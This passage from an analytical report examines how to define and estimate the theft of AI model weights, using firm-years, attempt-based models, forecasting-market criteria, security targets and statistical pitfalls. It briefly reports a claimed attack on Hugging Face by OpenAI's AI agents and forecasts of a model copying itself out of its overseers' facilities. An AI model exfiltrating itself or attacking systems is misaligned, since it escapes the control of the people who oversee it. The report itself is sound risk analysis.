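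Some published counts are narrower still and include only campaigns that a government has attributed to a culprit. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* lists 44 campaigns against entities in the United States between 2012 and 2024 that the federal government has attributed to actors working for nation-states. That is about 3.4 a year across the whole country. The list leaves out any campaign that the government missed or didn't attribute, so 3.4 shouldn't be read as the number of state campaigns that American companies face each year.

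### Firms are not interchangeable

Firm-years count every firm equally, even though one may keep its model weights in a single datacenter and another may run them in twenty. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque make the same criticism of reactor-years, which treat all reactors of the past 50 years as identical and their safety as constant.

Suppose each site holding weights adds 0.01 expected thefts a year. A developer with two sites then faces 0.02 expected thefts per firm-year, and a developer with 20 faces 0.20. If the larger developer opens ten more sites, its figure rises to 0.30 because the number of firm-years stays the same. The firms' security would appear to have worsened even though each site was as safe as before.

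Switching to site-years would fix this example but not the general problem. The risk from insiders depends more on how many people can read the weights than on how many buildings hold them. A state might ignore both and go after whichever firm has the best model. A small, single-site developer with an outstanding model could be in more danger than a large one with a mediocre model, so weighting firms by size could easily make the estimate worse.

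Mergers also distort the rate. If two of the eight firms merged but kept all their servers, and the yearly total stayed at 1.6 compromises, the rate would rise from 0.20 to 0.23 per firm-year even though nothing had become less secure.

A firm-year can cover very different amounts of activity, from a year of intensive work at a company with thousands of staff to a year in which a start-up trained one model. Aircraft-years have the same ambiguity. The American aviation regulator's limit for catastrophic failures is one per billion flight hours, which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) converts to one per 114,155 aircraft-years. The conversion divides a billion by 8,760, the number of hours in a year, so it assumes that an aircraft is always flying. An airliner that flew 3,000 hours a year would need about 333,000 years to reach a billion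 hours.

Firm-years are still the best starting point, mainly because outsiders can count them. Outsiders can see which companies train frontier models, but usually not how many sites hold the weights or how many employees can read them. A rate per firm-year also gives a developer one figure for its exposure across all its sites. Estimates can account for large differences between firms by giving separate rates, for example for firms with few sites and firms with many, and stating how many firm-years each rate is based on.

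### Attempts in models of AI risk

The eight-firm history can't be used to calculate a success rate per attempt, because it doesn't include how many firms each campaign tried to breach. Suppose that A tried all eight, B and C tried one each, and the nine failed campaigns tried two each. That makes 28 attempts and eight successes, or 29%. If the failed campaigns had each tried all eight firms, there would have been 82 attempts and a success rate of just under 10%. The firms would then look about three times as well defended, even though the same campaigns had breached the same firms.

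Valeriano and Maness consider failed attempts hard if not impossible to observe. EuRepoC (2023) includes only incidents that affected the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the target's systems, and it includes reported attempts and foiled operations only if they meet an additional condition. A success rate calculated from such records would be far too high. A developer can get a more accurate rate by hiring people to attack it, because it then knows about every attempt. That rate measures how the defenses perform against those testers, who are less secretive than a spy agency and may be less patient.

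Several recent quantitative models of AI risk nevertheless use attempts as their basic unit, and they have a good reason. Murray, Barrett and colleagues keep the number of actors separate from the number of attempts per actor because AI could affect the two differently, by giving more people an incentive to attack or by letting each attacker work faster. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply this approach to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a top-tier state. Their calculation comes down to

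expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × harm per success

Leaving out the last term gives the number of successful attacks per year. Suppose five groups each make four attempts a year, spread across eight developers, and 5% succeed. The expected total is 5 × 4 × 0.05, or one success a year. Dividing by eight gives an average of 0.125 successes per firm-year.

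The average is right for each firm only if attackers spread their attempts evenly. If half the attempts went to one developer, it would face 0.5 successes a year and the other seven about 0.07 each. To use an attempt-based model, a developer therefore also has to make an assumption about who attacks whom.

If AI then allowed each group to make eight attempts a year instead of four, the developers would suffer twice as many compromises, even though each attempt would still have a 5% chance of success. A security team that tracked only that percentage would correctly conclude that its defenses were as effective as before, but might miss that its exposure had doubled.

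The analyst also has to decide when an attempt begins. In some of their scenarios, Murray, Quarks and colleagues assume that reconnaissance, the scouting of a target, always succeeds. Complete failure at this step reduces the number of attempts in the model instead of the chance that an attempt succeeds. In the example, suppose that the groups scout 40 targets a year, give up on 20 and break into one. The success rate is 2.5% if an attempt begins with scouting and 5% if it begins afterward. Both definitions give one success a year, as long as the analyst uses the same one for the number of attempts and the success rate.

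Experts also find it harder to agree on quantities than on probabilities. When nine cybersecurity specialists estimated how AI would change each term for a ransomware attack on a smaller company, their answers varied much more for the quantities (the numbers of actors and attempts and the amount of harm), taken together, than for the chances of success. This may be partly because probabilities can't exceed 1, while quantities have no such limit. The researchers also had a language model estimate the terms in the role of various experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower.

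Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They model small and large companies separately in their ransomware scenarios, and small and large facilities in their infrastructure scenarios, to see whether AI lets attackers take on better-defended targets. None of the nine scenarios is specifically about stealing model weights. The closest is probably espionage at the OC5 level, where an attacker may need only one success. A thief who already has a developer's latest model has little reason to try again until the next one comes out, so there could be few attempts even when the chance of success is high.

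## Published probabilities and the event behind each

Forecasters have estimated probabilities from 7% to 78% for several quite different events that people loosely call the theft of an AI model. Each forecast had few participants, so the estimates are weak evidence about risk. They are more useful as examples of how to define an event.

The broadest question is *Will the model weights of any AI system developed by a frontier…* on Metaculus, a website that combines its members' forecasts. It covers weights "stolen or leaked" before 2030. The combined forecast was 57% in December 2024, from six forecasters, and 68% by August 2025, from seven.

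Manifold is a market where members bet play money, and the price serves as the probability. In May 2026, 36 traders had set the price of *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of…* at 41%. *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights from a…* stood at 50% in December 2025, with three traders.

The Metaculus question *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July…* is about a past attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents, and whether the agents also took OpenAI's weights. In September 2026, 14 forecasters put the chance of confirmation at 7%. The last two rows of the table come from Dean, who polled people at a security workshop and defined his own security levels for weights.

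| Figure | Event | Actor | Population | Unit | Period | Evidence standard | People and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57%, later 68% | Weights stolen or leaked | Anyone | Frontier labs | Whole group, at least once | Before 2030 | In practice, disclosed | 6, Dec 2024; 7, Aug 2025 |
| 41% | Weights stolen in a cyberattack | Anyone | Four named labs | Whole group, at least once | Before 2027 | The lab discloses it | 36, May 2026 |
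| 50% | Weights of a very large model stolen | Sophisticated Russian actor | Large developers | Whole group, at least once | Before 2030 | Attributed | 3, Dec 2025 |
| 7% | Any OpenAI weights exfiltrated | The AI agents | OpenAI | One incident | Confirmed before 2027 | Confirmed | 14, Sept 2026 |
| 78% agree | Frontier weights "most likely" stolen | A state | US companies | Whole group, at least once | Before 2030 | Occurred | 27, Nov 2024 |
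| 95% (a target) | Theft in under two months fails | Operation of a stated size | One developer | One attempt | Two months | Occurred | Dean, April 2025 |

Estimating one firm's risk from a figure for a whole group requires knowing how many firms are in the group. Over the roughly 4.4 years from August 2025 to the end of 2029, a 68% probability for the group works out to about 5% a year for each lab if there are five frontier labs, or about 1.3% if there are twenty.

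### Which thefts and leaks count

The stolen-or-leaked question also covers leaks by recipients of the weights. RAND counts one or two such cases, and another could resolve the question as Yes without anyone breaking into a lab. The 68% is therefore not a forecast about the defenses of a developer that shares its weights with nobody.

"Any AI system" is just as broad. A leak of AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, would fit the words "any AI system developed by a frontier AI lab", even though the model is not a chatbot. Manifold's market *Will AlphaFold 3 weights be leaked by 2025-01-31?* counted only leaks to the public through unauthorized channels, so it would not have resolved to Yes if a spy agency had stolen the weights and kept them secret.

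A Manifold market on when the weights of Apple's language models will leak uses a different threshold. The models run on customers' own devices, so customers already have the weights in some form. The market resolves to the date when anyone can download the weights online. A security researcher's demonstration of a leak is not enough.

Forecasts about a single model can be much narrower than they look. Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022) concerned a leak or hack of Meta's language model OPT-175B by the start of 2023. It drew 57 forecasters, ended at 1% and resolved as No. Two months later, Meta's next model, LLaMA, was leaked on 4chan. The forecasters were right about OPT-175B, but their 1% was not an estimate of the chance that Meta would lose control of a language model. A final figure also covers only the time left before the deadline,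 which by then may be a few days.

The Russian market has the most detailed criteria. The stolen model must have taken more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and its developer must have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A checkpoint counts if it comes from at least 70% of the way through training. At 70%, about 30% of the training cost is still unspent, so that checkpoint would fail the 10% threshold used as an example earlier. Another clause counts checkpoints with "frontier capabilities" but gives no test for them.

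Metaculus' *Will the estimated training FLOPs of any exfiltrated AI exceed the indicated…* defines its event by the number of computing operations (FLOPs) used to train the exfiltrated model. It pairs each deadline with a threshold, starting with "10e26" before 2026. In standard computer notation that means 10 × 10^26, or 10^27, but the intended threshold may well be 10^26. The theft of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations would count only under the second reading. "Exfiltrated" doesn't specify who takes the model, so a model that copied itself out would presumably count too.

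The markets also don't fully cover insiders. The four-lab market requires a cyberattack, and an employee who walks out with the weights on a drive may not have carried one out. The Russian market includes insiders who act for Russian interests but not those who act purely for personal gain, so it is unclear whether it would count an engineer who sells the weights to Russian intelligence because he needs the money.

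### Who has to confirm it

A forecasting website can't resolve a question based on a theft that nobody knows about. Even when the question's wording is "be stolen", the forecast is therefore closer to the probability of a disclosed theft than of any theft, and the true chance of a theft could be higher.

The four-lab market resolves Yes only if Meta AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses that it suffered a cyberattack and believes someone stole the weights of one of its proprietary models. An announcement by the FBI wouldn't be enough. The market's title uses the looser word "compromised", which could also cover access to the weights without theft.

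An incident in April 2026 shows why a question's exact wording matters. People got into Anthropic's restricted model Mythos, reportedly by guessing where it was (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). A comment on the four-lab market says the incident doesn't count because Anthropic said nobody had stolen the weights. This report classes it as unauthorized use, but someone settling the stolen-or-leaked question from headlines might have counted it. The same comment excludes distillation and OpenAI's 2023 breach, which involved an internal forum.

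The Russian market also requires attribution. A statement by the American government or the victim's government is enough, but a report by a security company needs backing from a major news outlet. Blaming "state-sponsored actors" is too vague. Two people could still settle the market differently, because one clause requires both theft and attribution before 2030, while another accepts attribution "during 2025-2030". A denial by the victim "weighs heavily" against a Yes but doesn't rule it out.

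Confirmation matters most in the Hugging Face question because the agents have already acted. A forecast of 7% could mean a 7% chance of a theft that is certain to be confirmed, or a 70% chance of a theft with only a 10% chance of confirmation by the end of the year. If false confirmations are ruled out, the forecast implies at least a 7% chance that the agents took weights.

### Numbers that are not chances of theft

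The second figure for the stolen-or-leaked question, 65%, is the forecasters' guess at the crowd's median answer, and is easy to mistake for their own forecast. Their guess was the same in December 2024 and August 2025, while their own forecast rose from 57% to 68%.

The 78% is the share of people who agreed with a statement, so it isn't a probability either. Dean reports that at a workshop in Berkeley in November 2024, 21 of 27 people agreed that a state actor "will most likely steal" frontier weights from an American company before 2030. Four were neutral and two disagreed. If "most likely" means a chance above 50%, most of the room put the chance above 50%, but the poll doesn't show how far above. If the four neutral people put it at about 50%, the average estimate could be anywhere from 46% (with everyone who agreed barely above 50%) to 89% (with all of them certain).

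A smaller poll in January 2025, with about ten participants, did ask for probabilities, but of other events. Participants gave a 46.9% chance that the American government would find out in less than a month if a state stole frontier weights from the United States in 2027. This estimate assumes the theft and covers only its detection. They also gave a 51% chance that 200 top researchers on an American government project would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person, even if the project had selected them to avoid this, though such a person may never gain access to the weights.

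Dean also estimates how likely a model is to succeed if it tries to copy itself out. For the leading American company in his scenario, the estimate rises from under 1% at the end of 2026 to 30% a year later. Turning this into a rate would require knowing how often the model tries. His definition is also wider than the one used here, because it includes a copy on any storage outside the buildings where the overseers meant the model to stay, even if that storage is in another building owned by the same developer.

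In the scenario, China steals an American model in early 2027. One trader on the four-lab market cites this as a reason to expect no theft in 2026, but a scenario needs some date for its theft, and a date in 2027 doesn't rule out a theft in 2026.

Other expert work is harder to use for estimating the probability of weight theft. Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports workshop participants' "significant concern" that security at frontier companies lags behind the value of their weights, but that concern can't be converted into a rate. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a large panel's forecasts of catastrophes, losses from cybercrime and government restrictions on a model's release. None of these events is itself a theft of weights, though a stolen model might contribute to any of them.

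### How little it takes to move a price

A bet of 78 units of play money against the four-lab market lowered its price from 43.3% to 39.6%. The site gives every new member 1,000 units, so any one of them could have moved the price much further.

The trader who placed that bet thought the right figure was 18%. Another, who had bet against the market when it stood at about 54%, put the chance at roughly 25%. Both accounts carry a robot symbol, so the traders may well be programs. Even so, their comments contain the most careful reading of the criteria on the page. The second trader points out that a thief must succeed in taking weights, not just code or documents, and that the lab must then announce the theft, which companies have strong incentives not to do.

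The Russian market's 50% is weaker still. With three traders, it may be little more than the price at which the market opened.

### Testing the figures for coherence

Readers can check such figures against each other, however many people made them. If every case of event A is also a case of event B, A can't be more probable than B. This check applies only if A is at least as narrow as B in event, actor, population, period and evidence standard.

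| Supposedly narrower | Supposedly broader | Figures | Nested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of four labs announces a theft before 2027 | Stolen or leaked before 2030 | 41%, 68% | Nearly. A lab could announce a theft that it wrongly believes in |
| Theft attributed to a Russian actor before 2030 | Stolen or leaked before 2030 | 50%, 68% | Nearly. A developer could pass the size tests without being a "frontier lab" |
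| Theft attributed to a Russian actor before 2030 | One of four labs announces a theft before 2027 | 50%, 41% | No. It has three more years and more firms, and no lab has to announce anything |
| Confirmation that the agents took OpenAI weights | One of four labs announces a theft before 2027 | 7%, 41% | Doubtful. OpenAI's own agents may not count as a cyberattack on OpenAI, and others could confirm it |
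| Exfiltrated AI above "10e32" before 2036 | The same before 2040 | None | Yes |

The third pair isn't a violation, even though a theft by Russians sounds narrower than a theft by anyone, because the deadlines and evidence standards differ. The only perfectly nested pair comes from a single question with two deadlines.

Even when one event is contained in another, the rule that the narrower event can't be more probable applies only to one person's beliefs at one time. The 68% came from seven people in August 2025, and the 41% came from different people nine months later. If the second estimate had been higher than the first, the reason might have been disagreement between the groups or news in the intervening months.

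The trader who gave 18% said the deadline was seven months away. At a steady rate, a 41% chance in seven months becomes 96% by the start of 2030, far above the 68% given for a broader event, which should be at least as likely. Both figures can hold only if the rate falls from about 0.9 a year to 0.2 after 2026. There could be a reason for such a fall, for instance that a lab was about to reveal an old theft, but more likely at least one figure is wrong. The trader's 18% becomes 70% by 2030, which is close to the 68%, but this match is weak evidence because it compares one trader, who may be a bot, with seven people.

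The Russian figure passes the test but is still hard to believe. If there is a 50% chance of a theft publicly attributed to Russia, an overall figure of 68% implies only a 36% chance of any other theft or leak when that one doesn't happen. Chinese spies, criminals, disgruntled employees and careless customers would together be less of a threat than Russia alone. According to the market's description, Russia does have a motive, since it can't make its own AI chips and could run a stolen model on the few it has. That motive makes a Russian theft worth taking seriously, but it hardly justifies ranking Russia above every other threat combined.

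### Converting two security targets

Security targets can also be stated as probabilities, and the two here cover different periods. Dean requires a 95% chance of withstanding an attempt to steal the weights in under two months. At his top level, the attempt is a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. A comment in an online discussion of "state-proof" security proposes that a top-priority Chinese effort should fail 80–90% of the time over two years.

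An attacker making back-to-back two-month attempts could make twelve in two years. If each has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that all twelve fail is 0.95^12, or 54%. The first target therefore allows a 46% chance of theft over two years, while the second allows 10–20%. To meet the second target under the same assumptions, a developer would need a 98.2–99.1% chance of defeating each attempt.

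Nearly all of the gap comes from the assumption about attempts.

| What happens in two years, at 5% for the first attempt | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 5% |
| Two independent attempts | 10% |
| Four independent attempts | 19% |
| Twelve independent attempts | 46% |
| Two teams at once, 24 independent attempts | 71% |
| Twelve attempts, each one percentage point likelier to succeed than the last | 74% |
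| Twelve attempts that all succeed or all fail together | 5% |

With two to four attempts the targets roughly agree, and with one attempt the first target is stricter. One attempt is realistic. Dean uses RAND's description of top-priority operations, which last several years, so an attacker might spend most of the two years preparing and only the last weeks copying. The two-month limit makes more sense as a limit on the copying than on the whole operation. Even the copying exceeds that limit in Dean's table for December 2025, where a 4-terabyte model and a transfer rate of 1 terabyte a month would mean four months of copying.

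It is also doubtful that the twelve attempts are independent. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the developer's storage has a flaw this attacker can exploit. If it does, the first attempt succeeds; otherwise all twelve fail, so the two-year risk is still 5%. But attackers learn from their failures, and changes to the developer's systems can introduce new flaws, both of which raise the risk. The 46% also assumes that the developer only just meets the 95% target, which is a minimum.

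Another assumption behind the 46% is that nobody steals the weights slowly. The first target ignores slow thefts, so a developer could meet it and still be almost certain to lose its weights to a patient thief. The two-year target counts slow thefts, but meeting it doesn't guarantee meeting the first. For example, a developer that faces only one attempt, a quick one with a 10% chance of success, would meet the two-year target and fail the first.

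The estimate also depends on which states are counted and how much effort they make. "Top-priority" could mean one of the three most important cyberattacks China runs that year, or one of the three most important aims of the whole Chinese state. The second reading implies a far stronger attack. The two-year target covers only China. If three states each made an independent effort with a 10–20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 27–49%.

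Targets would be easier to compare if they limited the probability of an outcome, for example "no more than a 10% chance that any state obtains a usable copy within two years, by any route and at any speed". The developer would then have to estimate the number of attempts itself, and readers could see what it had assumed.

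## Errors that come from mixing definitions

An argument about the risk to AI developers can be wrong even if every figure in it is accurate, because the people who collected a figure may have defined "compromise" differently from the people who quote it. Four errors of this kind are easy to make.

### Quoting an incident rate as a risk of theft

A cyber breach or attack does not usually end with the loss of a company's most valuable files. So although 69% of large British companies had a breach or attack last year, it would be a mistake to conclude that an AI developer, as a large company, has about a 69% chance of losing its model weights this year.

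The 69% comes from DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026). DSIT, the British government's technology department, surveyed 2,112 businesses, 155 of them large, and asked about failed attacks as well as successful ones. One large company said it blocks more than 1,000 phishing attempts a week. That company would count toward the 69% even if it blocked every attempt. Among businesses of all sizes that reported a breach or attack, the median cost of the most disruptive one was £0.

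The share of affected businesses falls steeply as the event gets narrower.

| Event in the past 12 months | All businesses | Large businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach or attack, including failed ones | 43% | 69% |
| Cyber crime | 19% | 48% |
| Cyber crime other than phishing | 3% | 6% |
| Outsiders accessed files or networks | 1% | 3% |
| Assets, trade secrets or intellectual property lost or stolen | under 0.25% | about 2% |

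The figures in the last row are calculated, because DSIT gives those shares only for businesses that had a breach or attack. Among large businesses, 69% had a breach or attack, and 3% of those had the narrowest event, which is about 2% of all large businesses. The broadest event was therefore more than 30 times as common as the narrowest for the same companies in the same year.

Quoting the 2% as the risk of weight theft would also be a mistake. The figure is based on about three companies in the sample and covers only losses that a company noticed and was willing to report. Few of the businesses surveyed own anything that a foreign state would spend years trying to steal, so a frontier developer's risk could be higher.

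News reports can make the confusion worse. *Over 40% of UK firms suffered cyber attack last year, survey finds* (Tobin, 2026) gives the 43% correctly but doesn't mention that it includes failed attempts. *Half of UK businesses fall to cyber attacks despite bolstered defences* (SecurityBrief UK, 2024) described the 50% of businesses counted in an earlier edition of the survey as having "succumbed", and blamed failing defenses. In that edition's technical report, *Cyber security breaches survey 2024* (DSIT, 2024), 64 businesses said ransomware had targeted their devices, but only nine said their software had failed to stop it. The report warns that some respondents may have misunderstood the question.

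The *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), from the research firm Cyentia Institute, uses a narrower definition. It counts publicly reported incidents that compromised the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a company's information, and estimates that a typical company has a 9.3% chance of at least one in a year. It also gives the probability for companies of different sizes as a multiple of the overall median.

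| Annual revenue | Multiple of the median | Multiple × 9.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Under $10 million | 0.60 | 5.6% |
| $10 million to $100 million | 0.67 | 6.2% |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 0.80 | 7.4% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 1.20 | 11% |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | 2.49 | 23% |
| Over $100 billion | 3.46 | 32% |

The last column is a rough conversion, since the multiples may cover a longer period than the 9.3%. For example, Cyentia puts information-sector companies at 1.55 times the median but gives their latest yearly probability as 8.4%.

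A developer with $50 billion in revenue would fall in the 23% row. But Cyentia's incidents include accidental leaks, defaced websites and system failures, none of which requires an intruder to get near a model. Even if every incident were a foothold, only 1.8% of footholds led to weight exfiltration in the illustrative chain used earlier, so the yearly chance of theft would be about 0.5%, almost fifty times lower than 23%.

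Cyentia's percentages also depend on which companies it counts in the denominator. Nobody knows how many organizations exist worldwide, so Cyentia uses those already in its incident database. This leaves out any company that has never had a recorded incident, but Cyentia defends it as the cautious choice. In the table, the largest companies' yearly probability is less than six times that of the smallest. When Cyentia instead divides incidents by the number of companies that exist in each size group, the largest companies' rate is over 1,000 times that of the smallest.

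### Pooling events of unequal importance

Suppose a developer records 100 compromises, of which 95 are footholds that went no further and five are thefts of weights. The developer then adds a login check that would have stopped half of the footholds, mostly those gained by opportunists with stolen passwords, but none of the thefts, which were carried out by skilled groups. Over the next period of the same length, the developer can expect 52.5 compromises, a fall of 47.5%, but the expected number of thefts is still five.

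If the developer's board concludes that the weights are now almost twice as safe, it assumes that every kind of compromise fell along with the total. A control that stopped half of all intruders regardless of skill would have that effect, but the total can't show whether this control works that way.

Crime figures can be even more lopsided than this example. DSIT estimates that British businesses experienced 5.19 million cyber crimes in a year, of which about 70,000, or 1.3%, were not phishing. If phishing halved, the total would fall by 49% even if hacking and ransomware did not change.

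A broad measure can also hide an improvement. Computer Weekly's *UK plc failing on multiple cyber measures* gives the share of large British businesses with any breach or attack as 74% in the 2024 survey. Two years later it was 69%, which looks like very little progress. Over the same period, the share that had experienced a cyber crime other than phishing fell from 16% to 6%, though the size of that fall is uncertain because the samples contained only about 160 large businesses each year.

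Medical researchers have studied the same problem in clinical trials. Many trials use a composite endpoint, which counts a patient who has any one of several events, such as death, a heart attack or a procedure to reopen an artery. *Problems with use of composite end points in cardiovascular trials* (Ferreira-González, Busse and colleagues, 2007) reviewed 114 trials of heart treatments and sorted the events by importance to patients. Of the 84 composites with enough data, 54% combined events that differed moderately or greatly both in importance and in how much the treatment affected them.

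The less important events were generally more common, and treatment reduced them more. In the control groups, the median rate was between 3.3% and 3.7% for each of the three most serious categories, compared with 12.3% for events of moderate importance, such as a hospital stay for chest pain. On average, the treatments reduced deaths by 8%, moderate events by 25% and minor ones by 33%.

In a trial with typical numbers, 3.5% of untreated patients might die and another 12.3% might have a moderate event, giving a composite rate of 15.8%. If treatment cuts deaths by 8% and moderate events by 25%, the composite rate falls to about 12.4%, a reduction of 21%. A patient who took 21% as the reduction in the risk of death would overestimate that effect by a factor of more than 2.5.

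Trial authors often encourage this reading. *Definition, reporting, and interpretation of composite outcomes in clinical trials* (2010) examined 40 trials, 16 of which found a statistically significant effect on their composite outcome. In 11 of those 16, the abstract wrongly implied that the treatment had also affected the most important event in the composite. In 13 of the 40, the definition of the composite changed between the abstract, methods and results.

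Security reports can have the same inconsistency. In its summary, Cyentia Institute says the yearly probability of an incident fell by 50% at the very largest companies but rose at companies with under $1 billion in revenue. In the main text, it says the probability fell by a third at the very largest companies, and the smaller companies it refers to are those with under $100 million in revenue.

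### Reading zero events as zero risk

Four years without a known theft of weights at five developers does not show that the risk is practically zero, because a real risk might not have produced a theft yet.

The five developers make 20 firm-years. At a true rate of λ thefts per firm-year, the chance of seeing none is exp(−20λ). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with an empty record, an analyst can set that chance to 5%:

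exp(−20λ) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/20 ≈ 0.15

The upper limit on the rate is 0.15 at 95% confidence. If the rate were higher, a record with no compromises would occur less than 5% of the time. That doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.15, since that chance also depends on what the analyst believed before looking at the record. Because −ln(0.05) is about 3, dividing 3 by the number of firm-years gives a close approximation of the limit.

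At a rate of 0.15 thefts per firm-year, the expected number of thefts across eight developers over five years is six, and the chance of at least one is 99.8%. Lowering the upper limit to 0.01 would take 300 firm-years without a theft, or more than 37 years for eight developers.

The calculation also assumes that the analyst would have known about every theft. The next table shows how often 20 firm-years would show no known thefts at several true theft rates, first if every theft is discovered and then if only one in ten is, as in the earlier grid of evidence standards.

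| True thefts per firm-year | Record looks clean, every theft known | Record looks clean, one in ten known |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 82% | 98% |
| 0.035 | 50% | 93% |
| 0.15 | 5% | 74% |
| 1.5 | almost never | 5% |

If only one theft in ten becomes public, the limit rises tenfold to 1.5 thefts per firm-year. Developers could then be losing their weights more than once a year on average with no theft on the public record, so the limit rules out almost no estimate that anyone believes.

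The limit also rises if one campaign can hit several developers. In the extreme case where every successful campaign takes weights from all five, the 20 firm-years amount to only four independent years, and the limit becomes 3/4, or 0.75 thefts per firm-year. The age of the record also matters. If no thefts were recorded in a year when models were worth much less to thieves, that is weak evidence about a year when states badly want them.

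None of these limits is a best guess. Treating the empty record as evidence of 0.15 thefts per firm-year would be the opposite mistake, because a rate of 0.01 fits the record much better. The record alone isn't enough to distinguish 0.01 from 0.001.

A figure reported as 0% may still include some cases. DSIT's table of outcomes gives 0% as the share of affected businesses that lost assets, trade secrets or intellectual property, but according to a note under the table, the true estimate is above zero and less than 0.5%. With about 612,000 affected businesses in Britain, up to about 3,000 could have had such losses.

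### Mistaking better counting for a growing threat

In the British survey, the share of businesses reporting a breach or attack rose from 32% in the 2023 edition to 50% in the 2024 edition. The two editions did not ask the same question, so this rise does not by itself show that attacks became more than 1.5 times as common in a year.

The two figures come from different questions, and Computer Weekly rightly warned its readers not to compare them. DSIT said that in the new wording it told businesses to include attacks that had no impact. It also asked whether ransomware or other malware had "targeted" any devices, instead of asking about computers "becoming infected". DSIT had always meant to include failed attacks but hadn't made that clear. It expected the new wording to raise the figures and made no comparison with earlier years.

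The real change in attacks between 2023 and 2024 is unknown because the survey question changed. The researchers could have measured it by asking half of the businesses the old question and the other half the new one. The figures from 2024 onward are comparable, and they fell from 50% to 43% and then stayed there. Someone who compared the latest figure with the one for 2023 would report that attacks had risen by a third, although the comparable figures show a decline.

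A new reporting duty can have the same effect even if the question stays the same. Suppose that, across the industry, outsiders reach a developer's research network four times a year, and one case in ten becomes public. The public then learns of two cases every five years. If a new rule raises the share to six in ten, the public learns of twelve cases in five years, a sixfold increase with no extra intrusions. Something similar could happen when a developer lists its shares and comes under a securities regulator's disclosure rule.

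Cyentia Institute found that publicly reported incidents rose from about 450 a quarter in 2008 to about 3,000 in 2024, and it attributes part of the early rise to new disclosure laws. It also found that the median loss from accidental disclosures and misuse by insiders fell from about $150,000 to $7,000. It explains that the laws brought many small incidents into the record that nobody would have heard about before. These incidents may also have become cheaper, but a 95% fall is easier to explain if the mix of recorded incidents changed.

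Better reporting explains only part of the increase. Cyentia attributes the faster growth since about 2019 largely to ransomware, which victims can hardly overlook because the attackers have to announce themselves to get paid. Treating every rising count as a change in reporting would therefore also be a mistake.

Incomplete records can also create a false decline. Cyentia's count appeared to drop in the last quarter of 2024 because many incidents take months or years to become public. Cyentia filled the gap with more than 3,500 incidents from Feedly, a service that tracks current news, and concluded that the drop wasn't real. That conclusion is probably right, but the two sources may not cover the same kinds of incident. The median loss among 2024 incidents with a known cost was $28.5 million in Feedly's data and $950,000 in Cyentia's own.

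Changing the denominator can also produce an apparent trend. Claims Journal (2020) reported Cyentia's estimates of the yearly chance of a breach, about 50% for the 250 largest American companies and 2% for small and mid-sized ones. That 2% is hard to compare with the 5.6% for the smallest companies in the table above, because earlier editions of the study gave both a lower and an upper estimate, and the 2025 edition gives only the upper one. Comparing the two figures anyway would suggest an almost threefold rise in five years. Cyentia's series for the typical company is a better comparison because it uses one method for every year, and it rises from 2.5% in 2008 to 9.3%. Even that series relies on publicly reported incidents, so some of the rise may come from disclosure laws.

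### Why analysts count broad events anyway

A defender of broad definitions could reply that narrow ones leave almost nothing to count. At the illustrative rates from earlier, eight developers would expect about 40 footholds over ten years but only 0.72 thefts of weights, with a 49% chance of no theft at all. If better security halved both rates, observers would easily notice the fall to 20 footholds but could not detect the fall to 0.36 expected thefts.

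Medical researchers use composite endpoints for the same reason: with more events, a trial needs fewer patients. *Composite outcomes in randomized trials*, a review of 167 trials, describes the trade-off in its subtitle, "greater precision but with greater uncertainty?"

Combining several outcomes into one measure is sometimes reasonable. *Validity of composite end points in clinical trials* gives the example of the HOPE trial, which tested the drug ramipril on 9,297 patients at high risk of heart trouble. The drug reduced deaths from cardiovascular disease from 8.1% to 6.1%, heart attacks from 12.3% to 9.9% and strokes from 4.9% to 3.4%. All three events are serious, they occurred at broadly similar rates, and the drug reduced each by between a fifth and a third, so a patient who knew only the combined result would not be badly misled about any of them.

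Footholds and weight thefts differ from each other more than the events in the HOPE trial did. The most common event in HOPE was two and a half times as frequent as the rarest, whereas footholds are 56 times as frequent as thefts in the illustrative chain. A stolen password is also much less serious than a stolen model, and a defense that works against one may do nothing against the other.

Foothold counts can still help if the analyst multiplies them by a stated share of footholds that end in theft. Forty footholds in 80 firm-years give a rate of 0.5, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.36 to 0.68. That is fairly precise, but the share is much less certain. If each of the three steps in the earlier chain could be twice or half as likely, the share could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 14%. Combining the extremes gives between 0.0008 and 0.10 thefts per firm-year, more than a hundredfold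 range. Even if the foothold rate were known exactly, the range would still be 64-fold, so after a certain point an analyst learns more by studying what intruders do once they are inside than by counting more break-ins.

The share of compromises that are thefts can also change when the defenses do. In the login check example, thefts rose from 5% of all compromises to 9.5% because the check mainly removed harmless ones. An analyst who kept using 5% would multiply it by 52.5 compromises and predict 2.6 thefts, when the developer should expect five. The share therefore needs a new estimate after every major change in security, including changes that reduced the number of footholds.

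## A written definition applied to the public record

An analyst can avoid most of these errors by writing a full definition before looking at any cases and then applying it the same way to every case. The next table gives an example with ten fields.

| Field | Rule |
|---|---|
| Asset | The victim's accounts, devices and systems, including any it rents, and any model weights it has not published |
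| Stage | The furthest stage that a source confirms: foothold, research-network access, weight access or weight exfiltration |
| Actor | Any person, group or AI agent acting without the victim's permission. The entry records which kind |
| Victim | The organization whose system the intruder controlled, or whose stored weights left |
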